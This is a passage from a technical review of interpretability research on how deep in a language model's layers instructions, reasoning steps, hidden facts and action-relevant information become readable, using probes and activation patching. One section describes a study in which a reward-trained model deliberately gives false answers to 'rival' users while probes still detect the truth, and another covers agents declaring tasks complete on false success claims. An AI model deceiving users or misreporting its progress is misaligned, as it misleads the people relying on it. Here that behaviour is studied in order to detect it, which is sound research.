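Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, examined a difference in the instructions. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B each multiple-choice question twice, once with a support prompt to select the correct options and once with an elimination prompt to select the wrong ones. The two prompts share an answer key, so a consistent model should reach the same answer either way. The test set had 4,607 questions from 17 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 1,015 Chinese medical questions.

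To compare the two framings, Gao and colleagues added a new token with no learned meaning to the end of every prompt. They padded the instructions so that the token had the same position in both versions, then recorded its vector at each layer. In plots for Qwen-2.5-7B, the vectors from the two framings were largely mixed at layer 1, clearly separate at layer 11 and less separate at layer 27.

They also scored the separation at each layer. They took short stretches of neighbouring coordinates from the marker's vector and reduced each stretch to one number per prompt. For each stretch, they divided the mean difference between paired prompts by the standard deviation of those differences (Cohen's $d$), then averaged the largest results. Because averaging only the largest results can show some separation even in noise, they repeated the calculation ten times with the framing labels shuffled.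 The shuffled scores were low at every layer, while the scores with the true labels peaked clearly in the middle layers.

Using 50 training questions, Gao and colleagues selected the layers that scored at least 80 per cent of the maximum, and fixed this choice before running the test questions. The selected layers were 11 to 20 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 21 to 40 of 40 in GLM-4-9B. In a check on Qwen-2.5-7B with 1,000 questions and 500 resamples, most of the highest-scoring layers again fell between 11 and 20. Gao and colleagues describe the separation as weakening towards the end in both models. But the range for GLM-4-9B includes its last layer, so the score there is still at least 80 per cent of the maximum.

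They then ran each prompt again and replaced the marker's vectors in the selected layers with those from the other framing of the same question. Accuracy rose in every setting:

| Model and test | Support prompt | Elimination prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| GLM-4-9B, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 |

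The overlap between the questions answered correctly under the two framings also grew by 1.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Replacing the marker's vectors with zeros or with vectors from random prompts distorted the responses much more than the swap did. Swapping the vectors of the last ordinary token instead had little effect. These controls suggest that the answers changed in response to the content of the swapped vectors, not just to the disturbance.

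The early-layer vectors of the two framings are evidently not interchangeable, even though they look alike in plots. Gao and colleagues swapped vectors between the framings at different depths of Qwen-2.5-7B and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted, using the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). The average shift was 1.63 for layers 3 to 5, 1.49 for layers 11 to 20, and 1.64 for layers 25 to 28. Swapping interchangeable vectors at layers 3 to 5 should have changed almost nothing.

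The middle layers also separate prompts by framing rather than by correct answer. A support prompt and an elimination prompt for the same question fall into different clusters even though they have the same correct answer, while two support prompts with different correct answers fall into the same cluster. The experiment shows at what depth an instruction becomes visible and that this part of the model's state affects its answers, but it does not show at what depth an answer of A can be distinguished from an answer of C.

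### The same word in different reasoning steps

Two passages can be easy to tell apart early in a network just because they use different words. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing occurrences of the same token in different contexts. They had models write out solutions to math problems and used GPT-5 to label passages with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion or breaking a problem into parts. GPT-5's label matched the majority of human annotators in 64 of 84 sampled passages, so the labels are useful but noisy.

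The shared-token experiment used tokens that were among the ten most frequent for both of two operations. Deduction and decomposition, for example, shared "a", "is", "of", "so", "that", "the" and "to". The experiment plotted every occurrence of these tokens at each layer of Qwen3-8B on two axes, one for each operation. Occurrences from the two operations were mixed in the early layers, gradually separated in the middle and later layers, and mixed again to some extent in the last.

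Since the tokens are identical, the separation must come from their context or position. Jeong and colleagues tested the role of context by preventing the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The token's vector then aligned less with the passage's operation.

Jeong and colleagues based the shared-token result on plots, but they also measured how well whole passages separate by operation in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. They fitted a linear projection on one set of passages and tested it on another, usually with the vector of each passage's middle token. They scored separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage of the target operation scores higher than a randomly chosen passage of any other operation. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separation was strongest in the middle layers of all three models.

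Word choice and position explain part of this separation. With vectors averaged over each passage, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.937. A classifier given only the words reached 0.849, and one given only the passage's position in the solution reached 0.718. Random labels gave much lower scores than the true ones. When the researchers compared passages with similar words but different operations, the results favoured the operation over the wording for all eight operations, though the evidence was clear for only five.

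Here too, the depth of separation depended on the readout. Averaging over a passage often revealed its operation at earlier layers than reading a single token did. Jeong and colleagues' explanation is that in early layers the signal sits on a few telling words, which an average includes but a single token may miss. By the middle layers, the signal has spread over the passage. However, the operation doesn't determine the final action, since two solutions can recall a formula at the same point and reach different answers, or use different operations and reach the same answer.

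### Hidden facts in games

In a game, the best action often depends on something the player can't see, such as an opponent's strategy. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested whether models work out such facts and use them. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play three kinds of game: repeated games with two actions, a variant of poker, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player secretly doesn't know the chosen word. They trained linear probes on vectors from intermediate layers at the last position of the prompt, just before the model chose its action.

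The probes recovered the hidden facts better than simple baselines did. In the repeated games, a linear predictor given only the raw game history did almost as well as the probes at identifying the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past actions. But it stayed near chance on facts that require more calculation, such as which of two possible types the opponent was. So for those facts, the probes were detecting something the model had computed.

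Probes were less accurate on facts that required more inference. When the prompt described two types of opponent by their strategies, probes on the larger models identified the type with more than 75 per cent accuracy. When each type had different strategies for two kinds of round, accuracy fell below 65 per cent. When the model had to derive the strategies from payoffs, accuracy stayed low or fell further, sometimes almost to chance.

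How easily probes could read a fact also varied with its place in the prompt. In round 15, probes on Llama 3.1 70B needed little training to recover the opponent's first and most recent actions, and the most training to recover actions from the middle rounds. Two game histories that differ only in a middle round are therefore harder for such a probe to tell apart than two that differ in the first round, even at the same layer.

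A fact can be readable at the last position without determining the action, so the layer where the fact becomes readable need not be the layer where the action does. Sobotka and colleagues shifted the models' vectors along the direction that a probe had learned for the opponent's strategy. In the repeated games, this moved the models' play towards the play expected against such an opponent in only about 70 per cent of trials, where chance was 50 per cent. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the result was about chance. The larger models also chose the best response most often in the condition where the opponent's type was hardest to read. They may have worked directly from the payoffs and past actions without identifying the type.

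### Comparing the depths

The depths are easier to compare as fractions of each network:

| Study | Model | What became visible | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Llama3-8B | correct option leads | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama2-7B | correct option leads | 19 of 32 | 59% |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | correct option leads | 30 of 36 | 83% |
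| Gao and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | framing, strongest range | 11–20 of 28 | 39–71% |
| Gao and colleagues | GLM-4-9B | framing, strongest range | 21–40 of 40 | 53–100% |

The first three rows give the point where an average changes sign, while the last two give a range of strong separation, so they don't measure the same thing. In all the studies, though, a readout at one position separates inputs poorly in the first layers and much better from around the middle. This fits the depths given earlier for the shift towards the next token in Gemma-2-2B (65 per cent) and for the detection of failed steps in agent models (about half).

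The studies differ on what happens in the last layers. In most of Shi and colleagues' results, the correct option keeps its lead to the last layer, but the framing in Qwen-2.5-7B and the reasoning operation in Qwen3-8B become less distinct again. A plausible reason is that the last layers prepare the next token, and information already used no longer needs to be distinct. If so, the deepest layer is the best place to read the action, but not necessarily the facts behind it.

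Qwen3-4B's late crossing may partly come from the logit lens, which finds an answer only when the vector encodes it in the form that the model's output step uses. A trained probe can find an answer in any direction, and might find the deciding information well before layer 30. Either way, the Llama results don't give a depth that also works for Qwen3-4B. A method that stops 60 per cent of the way through the layers would be just past the crossing in both Llama models but about eight layers short of it in Qwen3-4B.

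All the depths in the table come from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. But Jeong and colleagues found the same peak in the middle layers of Gemma4-31B, and the probes of Sobotka and colleagues worked in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Companies don't give outside researchers access to the internal vectors of the strongest commercial models, so Sobotka and colleagues could test those models only by their behaviour. The tasks were also limited to multiple-choice questions, mathematics and games. None of these experiments traced an agent's decision to call a tool or refuse a request.

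### Why a plot or a probe score doesn't count aliased pairs

Counting aliased pairs requires the final action for every input, the distance between every two inputs whose actions differ, and a tolerance for how close two inputs must be to count as alike. A plot coloured by framing or operation shows none of these. Suppose a plot shows 100 support prompts in one cluster, 25 for each correct answer from A to D. They form 4,950 pairs, of which 3,750 need different answers. The gap between this cluster and the elimination prompts does not show how far apart the two prompts in any of those pairs are.

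Overlap in a plot is weak evidence of aliasing, since the plot may leave out the direction in which the inputs differ. Gao and colleagues' layer-by-layer plots are computed from only six neighbouring coordinates of a vector with thousands.

Sobotka and colleagues plotted vectors from Llama 3.1 70B using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the vectors vary most. Even in round 15, the opponent's first action lined up with axes of greater variation than the opponent's type did. A plot that kept only the axes with the most variation could therefore show the two types overlapping, although a linear probe can tell them apart fairly well.

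A probe score uses more of the vector, but it summarises a whole set of inputs. For example, an AUROC of 0.937 for 60 passages of one operation and 420 of the others means that about 1,600 of the 25,200 pairs with one passage from each group are in the wrong order. The number of aliased pairs can be different, because two passages can be in the wrong order and still lie far apart, or be in the right order with scores so close that any reasonable tolerance would merge them. A low score at one position also leaves open whether another position, or an average over several, would have separated the same inputs.

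## Is the deciding difference absent from the shallow layer, or only missed by the readout?

When a readout at a shallow layer fails to tell two inputs apart, the deciding difference may be missing from the vectors it reads, or it may be there in a form the readout can't detect. If the difference is there, a better readout of the same layer will find it; otherwise, one has to look at another position or a deeper layer. Researchers investigate this with probes and activation patching, either of which can mislead when used alone. Probes test whether a property can be read from a layer, and activation patching tests whether changing a layer's vectors changes what the model does.

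### Missing from where?

As explained earlier, if two prompts lead a model to different next tokens, their activations must differ at some position in every layer. A readout that covers only one position can still miss the difference, because it is absent there or too faint to detect. The activations are guaranteed to differ only when the model chooses different actions. If the best action depends on a fact the model doesn't know, no readout of any layer will find that fact.

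A probe can also miss information that the layer contains. It may have had too few training examples, or no straight line may separate the property's values, as with the parity of the rearrangements in some of Li and colleagues' models. The training examples may also differ too much from the test cases. In *Claim Laundering*, a probe trained on artificial states and tested on real phone screens reached an AUROC of only 0.63, while probes trained on real screens reached 0.77 to 0.80 on apps left out of their training data.

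A probe's success on new data is more informative than its failure, because no calculation can extract information that a vector doesn't contain. But the probe may have done part of the model's computation itself, and the model may never use the information the probe extracts.

### How much of the work does the probe do?

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, the size of the probe changed the apparent result. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained language models sequences from hidden Markov models and looked for the belief state, the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. Most of their probing used Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector.

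Their probe finds the $k$ directions along which a layer's vectors vary most, then uses linear regression to predict the belief from a vector's coordinates along those directions. The number of directions, $k$, is the probe's rank. For a process with three hidden states, a probe of rank 9 has 30 coefficients to fit (nine weights and a constant per state), and one of rank 243 has 732.

At rank 9, the probe recovered the belief well in layers 0 to 3 and 20 to 26, but less well in between. At rank 243, it recovered the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards, so the weaker results in the middle layers came from the probe's low rank, not from a loss of information. Dai and colleagues explain that the middle layers spread the belief over many directions, while the early and late layers concentrate it in the few with the most variation. Across nine processes, scores improved little beyond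 a rank of about 64 to 128, and the noisier processes needed more directions.

A probe of rank 243 could compute a good estimate of the belief by itself, even from a layer that stores only the last five observations. Three possible symbols can form $3^5 = 243$ different runs of five observations. Suppose the layer records which run just occurred as 243 numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Any quantity that depends only on the last five observations is then a weighted sum of these numbers, and the regression could learn the weights like entries in a look-up table. Dai and colleagues similarly prove that the best prediction of the next observation is a linear function of such a record.

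A linear probe could approximate the belief from just fifteen numbers that record which of three symbols appeared at each of the last five positions, by adding up the evidence from each position. So the high score at layer 1 shows that the vector contains most of the information needed to compute the belief, but not that the model has computed it by that layer.

As a control, Dai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the training examples, refitted the probe and tested it on correctly labelled data. This can detect a probe flexible enough to fit any target, but not one that calculates the belief from retained observations, because shuffling also breaks the link between observations and beliefs.

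A more direct control is to give a simple classifier only the text. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B to read whether certain files in a small simulated file system were locked. The probes had an average balanced accuracy of 0.79 (0.5 is chance), while a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt reached 0.77. The probes therefore gave little evidence that the model had computed anything beyond what the words revealed.

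Another option is to choose a property that a linear probe can't compute from its ingredients. In one task from Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues, P and Q, and a rule such as "The overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". The answer depends on both facts together:

| | Rule says "more than" | Rule says "fewer than" |
|---|---|---|
| P is longer | 1 | 0 |
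| P is shorter | 0 | 1 |

The ones are in opposite corners of the truth table, so no weighted sum of the two facts gives the answer. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16, then rose to an AUROC of 1.000 in deeper layers. When the prompt stated the answer outright, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model combined the facts itself, although its policy may not rely on that combination.

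Even here, chance performance at layer 16 doesn't show that the two facts were missing. A probe that could multiply them might have found the answer earlier by combining them itself. No level of probe capacity rules out both missing information that is present and computing an answer that the model hasn't. A probe that does some of the calculation is acceptable for predicting an action early, but not for determining what the model has computed by that layer.

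### When two labels coincide

A probe can also learn a different property from the one its label names. In Jayabahu's main experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give a rival the opposite bit. The true bit and the prescribed answer therefore match in every conversation with an ally. If a researcher fits a probe on those conversations alone, the data don't determine whether it detects the true bit or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels on the fitting data perfect aliasing.

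With a rival, the labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so the same probe's AUROCs for detecting the two must add up to one. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by rewards to play the game answered falsely in every rival conversation tested. At its final layer, probes fitted on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth across three training runs.

An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, not that the model has erased the truth. Reversing the probe's scores would give 0.994, whereas a vector with no trace of the bit should give about 0.5. Probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same held-out rival conversations. They also had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.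 Since the prompt states the bit, these probes may be reading a retained copy of it.

Perfect aliasing is between two labels across a training set, while aliasing by a model or its readout is between two inputs. A researcher's labels can be perfectly aliased even if the model keeps every pair of inputs far apart, because the problem comes from the choice of examples. Probing a deeper layer doesn't fix this, but adding examples on which the labels disagree can. However, more examples won't help if the deciding information hasn't reached the position that the probe reads.

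Mouseli and Moayedi's file system has a partial version of the same problem. The prompt first lists which files are locked, and later announcements say that a file's lock has been switched, without giving the new value. The last value written in the prompt is usually still correct, so a probe trained to read the current lock can do fairly well by reading the written value instead. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with pairs of prompts that differed only in one file's opening value. At layer 8 of Qwen3-8B, the probe ranked 91 per cent of pairs correctly when the lock had not been switched, but only 11 per cent when it had been switched once. At layer 20, it ranked 51 per cent of the switched pairs correctly, which is about chance. An average over ordinary prompts would hide this failure, even though an agent especially needs the current value when a lock has recently changed.

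Refitting a probe for each condition also makes its scores harder to interpret. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of its instructions and fitted a new truth probe on the ally conversations for each. The AUROCs of these probes in rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe, fitted on a separate reference instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on identical conversations, although both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations. Studies that compare layers usually fit a new probe at each layer, so a change in score between layers can likewise come from the probe rather than the representation.

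### Readable inside the model but barely used

As mentioned earlier, the agent models in *Claim Laundering* hold evidence about a step's outcome that their decision scores hardly reflect. The paper calls this a decodability gap. The AUROCs below are for detecting the real outcome in three open models when the agent's record always claimed success, so that only the observation could reveal a failure:

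| Setting | Model's own decision score | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Phone screens | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Simulated household tasks | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| Simulated online shopping | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last two settings are less impressive because failed steps there leave distinctive text, such as "Nothing happens.", and a classifier given only the text also scores 1.00. On phones, the failure is implicit in a long description of the screen, and the text classifier scored only 0.59 over all cases, against 0.77 to 0.80 for the probes. The phone results are therefore the best evidence that the models had extracted something useful about the outcome.

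This evidence had some effect on the models' outputs. For one model, decider-4b, a phone screen showing that the step had worked multiplied the probability of declaring the task complete by about 1.05. Recording an attempted step that had no effect multiplied it by about 3, and adding a false claim of success multiplied it by another 2.2. The screen's effect was far too small to correct the decision.

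A probe's score isn't an upper limit on the information a layer contains. In the cases with a claim, the probe on the original decider-4b detected the outcome with an AUROC of 0.74. After further training on phone examples, the model's own output reached 0.84. The training may have changed what the intermediate layers compute, so the original model may not have held all the information behind the higher score, but 0.74 may not be the most that anyone could recover.

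### False answers that resemble correct ones

Sometimes even a better readout would find little. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. A model may correctly complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" with "Chicago", then wrongly give the same completion for "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Both answers draw on the same strong association between Obama and Chicago.

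Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 more than 12,000 factual questions each. To find which false answers relied on an association with the subject, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They labeled a false answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

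Probes on the models' internal states separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but the range was only 0.57 to 0.69 for associated hallucinations. In Llama-3-8B, the last-position vectors of associated hallucinations also overlapped heavily with those of correct answers. The study design accounts for some of this similarity, because the researchers selected false answers that depend on the subject as correct answers do. But the similarity also appeared when they disrupted other parts of the computation.

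They then trained Llama-3-8B to refuse one kind of false answer while keeping its correct ones. It refused 82 per cent of new unassociated hallucinations, but only 33 per cent of new associated ones. This suggests that the weak probe scores were not due only to the probes, since training the model itself didn't produce a reliable distinction either.

The signal in these results is weak but present. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, and another readout might do better. But there is less reason to expect a hidden answer here than in the phone agents. The phone agent's prompt includes a screen that shows whether the step worked, while nothing in the prompt about Obama's birthplace indicates whether "Chicago" is true. If the model has no correct association to draw on, it may not contain the information needed for the best answer. The vectors for the two Obama prompts will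 still differ because the prompts do, but that difference need not indicate which answer is true.

### How activation patching tests for use

To find out whether an action depends on a particular part of the model's state, researchers can change that part and see what happens. In the file-system experiments, they did so as follows:

1. Take two prompts that match except for one deciding fact, such as whether a file is locked. Check that they lead to clearly different outputs.
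2. Run the model on the version in which the file is locked and save its vectors.
3. Run the model on the unlocked version, but at one layer replace the vectors at chosen positions with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally and measure how far the output moves towards that of the locked version.

For an output $x$, such as the log-probability of a command to move the file, Mouseli and Moayedi report the recovered fraction

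$$R = \frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}{x_{\text{locked}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}.$$

If the log-probability is $-2$ in the unlocked version, $-8$ in the locked version and $-5$ after patching, $R$ is 0.5. $R$ is 0 if the patch had no effect and 1 if it reproduced the whole difference.

If the researchers replaced the vectors at every position in one layer, $R$ for the next token would have to be 1, because the later layers depend only on those vectors. The test becomes informative when the patch covers less, such as one position or one direction within a vector. For a direction given by a unit vector $u$, the patched vector is

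$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{unlocked}} + u\,u^\top\big(h_{\text{locked}} - h_{\text{unlocked}}\big).$$

This patch copies only the part of the difference that lies along $u$. If $u$ is the direction a probe reads, the patch tests whether changing the component the probe reads also changes the model's output.

An accurate probe can fail this test. Suppose that a vector consists of two numbers. The first is $s + n$, where $s$ is 1 for a locked file and $-1$ for an unlocked one, and $n$ is noise that varies widely between prompts. The second is $n/10$. A good probe subtracts ten times the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves $s$, so it reads along the direction $(1, -10)$. Two prompts that differ only in the lock differ by $(2, 0)$, and the part of this difference along the probe's direction is

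$$\tfrac{2}{101}(1, -10) \approx (0.02, -0.2).$$

Patching along that direction moves the first number by 0.02 instead of 2. If the later layers use only the first number, the patch recovers about 1 per cent of the effect, even though the probe is always right.

### Directions that read the state and directions that change the action

Mouseli and Moayedi found a very similar pattern in trained models. They asked the model whether a file was locked and measured which answer it favoured. A logistic probe at the last position distinguished locked from unlocked files with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 from layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, but patching along the probe's direction recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the answer.

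Patching along the average difference between matched locked and unlocked prompts recovered about as much as replacing the whole vector. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to this average difference, as $(1, -10)$ is to $(1, 0)$ in the example. Patching along random directions recovered nothing, so the recovery is unlikely to have come from simply disturbing the vector.

They then ended the prompt with a cue for a command instead of a question, and measured the probability of a command to move the file. At the last position of the prompt, the average difference estimated for this action recovered most of the effect of replacing the whole vector. The directions estimated for the answer about the file's state recovered at most 0.02. In this task, a direction that controls the model's answer about the lock has almost no effect on whether the model moves the file.

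The model's action and its answer also depended on different positions in the prompt. In a matched experiment, the two prompts shared the same history and differed only in the ending. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, patching the history, except for the token that stated the lock, recovered 0.57 of the effect on the action. Patching the same part of the history never recovered more than 0.19 of the effect on the answer about the state at any layer tested, while patching the question tokens recovered up to 0.72. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the endings differ in wording and the answer is a single word while the action is a three-token command. Still, it shows that a model may rely on different parts of the prompt to answer a question about a fact and to act on that fact.

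Dai and colleagues found a similar problem in their study of hidden Markov models. They compared processes in which the last observation almost identifies the hidden state with processes in which a good prediction requires many observations. In both kinds, a linear probe could read out the prediction that the last observation alone would give. Patching that representation steered the model's output in the easier processes but had essentially no effect in the harder ones. So a quantity that a probe can read may affect the model's output for some inputs and not for others.

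In the harder processes, the belief was already readable in layers 0 to 2, but replacing the whole vector at the last position there did not steer the output. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the early representation at all, because later layers can still get information from earlier positions, which the patch leaves unchanged. When Dai and colleagues replaced the vectors at several preceding positions and left the last one alone, the effect grew with the number of positions replaced, especially in later layers. With noisy observations, replacing the vectors at four to six positions was often enough to transfer the other sequence's belief.

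Patching a whole vector transfers every difference between the two inputs at that position, not just the deciding one. Patching one direction is more specific, but as Mouseli and Moayedi point out, a large effect shows only that changing that direction is enough to shift the output. The model may normally rely on other directions as well.

### What probes and patches support together

The table applies when the probe was tested on new data and the two inputs lead to different actions. "Whole vector" means the vector at the position the probe reads.

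| Probe | Patch | What the results support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Changing the probe's direction changes the action | The difference is present, and this direction can influence the action | Belief state in later layers (Dai and colleagues) |
| Succeeds | Changing the whole vector changes the action, but changing the probe's direction does not | The difference is readable, but the action depends mainly on other directions | State directions and the move command (Mouseli and Moayedi) |
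| Succeeds | Changing the whole vector has no effect | The difference is readable, but there is no sign that the action depends on this position at this layer; other positions may supply the same information | Belief state in layers 0–2 in the harder processes (Dai and colleagues) |
| Fails | Changing the whole vector changes the action | Something that matters to the action is present, and the readout probably misses it | Prompt framings that overlap in plots of early layers (Gao and colleagues) |
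| Fails | Changing the whole vector has no effect | The difference may be absent from this position; a stronger readout and patches covering several positions are needed to check | Outcome of a phone step before about layer 16 (*Claim Laundering*) |

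## What does it cost to act on an aliased representation?

Anyone who acts on a shallow readout has to take the same action for every input that shares it. This causes a loss only if those inputs call for different actions, and the size of the loss depends on how much the choice matters for each input. *Revelation Control* (Wang, 2026) proves an exact formula for the loss when there are two actions to choose between. Its inputs are saved training states of a language model, and its actions are ways to continue the training. The proof doesn't depend on what the inputs or actions are, so the formula also holds for prompts grouped by a readout of one layer.

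### One action for a whole group

Suppose a filter must allow or block an agent's command. Let $g(x)$ be the action gap, here the value of allowing minus the value of blocking, and take a group of inputs that share a readout. Let $a$ be the average of the positive part of the gap in this group, and $b$ the average of the negative part:

$$a = \mathbb{E}[\max(g, 0)], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[\max(-g, 0)].$$

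Both averages cover the whole group, so an input with a gap of $-0.5$ adds nothing to $a$ and counts as 0.5 in $b$. The average gap is $a - b$. The proof measures everything against blocking every input:

1. Someone who knows each input's gap allows only the inputs with a positive gap, and gains $a$ on average.
2. Someone who knows only the group gains $a - b$ by allowing everything and 0 by blocking everything, so the most they can gain is $\max(a - b, 0)$.
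3. The difference is $a - \max(a - b, 0) = \min(a, b)$.

The total cost is the average of $\min(a, b)$ over all groups, weighted by how often each group occurs.

Suppose 60 per cent of the inputs in a group have a gap of $+0.2$ and 40 per cent have a gap of $-0.5$. Then $a = 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and $b = 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, so the merger causes a loss of 0.12. Blocking is the best single action, although it is wrong for most of the group. A classifier trained to pick the right action as often as possible would allow these commands and lose 0.20. The formula therefore gives the smallest possible loss, and a badly chosen action loses more.

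We can bound the loss from the merger without knowing every gap. If at least 60 per cent of a group has a gap of $0.2$ or more, and at least 40 per cent has a gap of $-0.2$ or less, the loss is at least $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$.

### Differences that cost nothing

If all the gaps in a group have the same sign, either $a$ or $b$ is zero, so giving the whole group its best single action loses nothing. This holds however much the gaps vary, even if one is 0.01 and another is 50. A readout can therefore estimate an action's value very poorly and still be good enough to choose the right action.

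For the same reason, a more informative readout can have no value. Suppose a deeper layer splits the group above into two equal halves. In one half, 70 per cent of the inputs have a gap of $+0.2$ and 30 per cent have a gap of $-0.5$, for an average of $-0.01$. In the other, the split is 50 to 50 and the average is $-0.15$. The deeper readout gives more information about the inputs, but blocking remains the best action for both halves. To compare two readouts with the formula, one replaces each input's gap with the average gap given the more informative readout. Here both averages are negative, so $a = 0$ and the refinement has no value.

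With more than two actions, $\min(a, b)$ no longer applies, but Wang proves more generally that merging loses no value exactly when one action is best for essentially every input in the group. An extra action can also reduce the loss. Suppose the filter can ask the user for confirmation, which is worth 0.15 more than blocking for the first kind of input and 0.05 less for the second. Asking then gains 0.07 on average over blocking. Full knowledge of each input would still gain 0.12, so merging now loses only 0.05.

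Running the rest of the network is another such option. If the last layer would reveal each input's gap, running it is worthwhile for a group when $\min(a, b)$ exceeds the penalty for the extra computation. This calculation covers only one decision. When the same action is right for all of a group's inputs, aliasing them does no harm in that decision, but it can do harm later if another decision depends on the difference that the representation has lost.

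### The worst case and the average

*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang et al.) has a related result about rules that predict an action's outcome using only a compressed summary of a model's state. The summary covers the model's whole state at some point in its computation, not one layer, but the argument applies to any readout that merges inputs.

If two inputs share a summary, a rule that uses only the summary must make the same prediction for both. By the triangle inequality, the distances from that prediction to the two real outcomes add up to at least the distance between the outcomes, so the rule errs by at least half that distance on one of the inputs. Its worst-case error is therefore at least half the largest difference in outcome between inputs that share a summary. For example, if the outcomes are gaps of $+0.2$ and $-0.5$, they differ by 0.7, and the rule errs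 by at least 0.35 on one of the inputs.

This bound applies to prediction errors, which may not affect the decision. If two merged inputs have gaps of 0.1 and 5.1, any single prediction of the gap is off by at least 2.5 for one of them, but allowing both loses nothing.

The bound also ignores how often each input occurs. For the average case, Wang and colleagues use squared error. The best prediction is then the group's mean, and the error that remains is the variance within the group:

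$$\min_f \mathbb{E}\big[(g - f)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g - g')^2\big],$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the gaps of two inputs drawn independently from the group. A rare exception contributes little because few such pairs include it. In the table, the inputs not listed in the first column all have a gap of $+0.2$:

| Exceptions in the group | Worst-case error, at least | Smallest average squared error | Value lost, $\min(a,b)$ |
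|---|---|---|---|
| 40% at −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.118 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% at −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% at −500 | 250.1 | 250 | 0.20 |

The second row shows why a representation that merges some inputs badly can still do well on average. In the third row, the exceptions are just as rare but so harmful that the filter should block the whole group, even though this loses nearly all the value of the harmless commands.

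If outcomes are partly random, for example because the model samples its tokens, the variance includes that randomness too, so a high average error doesn't show that the representation has lost information.

### Early exit

A language model with early exit saves computation by acting on the readout of an intermediate layer. At each layer where it can stop, the readout assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the most likely token's probability reaches a threshold, the model outputs that token and skips the remaining layers. Stopping early does not reduce quality if the full network would have produced the same token or an equally good one.

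Teerapittayanon and colleagues used early exit in neural networks in 2016. According to *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025), Elbayad and colleagues brought it to text generation in 2020, with depth chosen separately for each token. Schuster and colleagues added calibrated confidence thresholds in 2022.

Recent estimates of how much computation early exit can save differ widely. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, looked for an upper limit by telling the exit rule how similar each layer's output is to the final one, which a real system can't know in advance. When they allowed accuracy to fall by about five percentage points, Llama2-7B could skip 4.69 per cent of its layers on MMLU, Llama3-8B only 0.18 per cent, and OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model 7.26 per cent.

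These low figures may partly reflect the readout, since Wei and colleagues read the intermediate layers with the logit lens. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) also used the logit lens, at layer 12 of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. He counted an early token as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. At most 1.4 per cent of the early tokens passed. After he trained a single matrix to translate the layer's vectors into the form that the model's output step takes as input, 61 to 78 per cent passed.

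Replacing the matrix with a small neural network raised acceptance only from 63.8 to 64.5 per cent. Kaplan concludes that the missing information isn't available at that depth, but the network had largely memorised its training examples, so more data might have helped.

### Early exit with controlled risk

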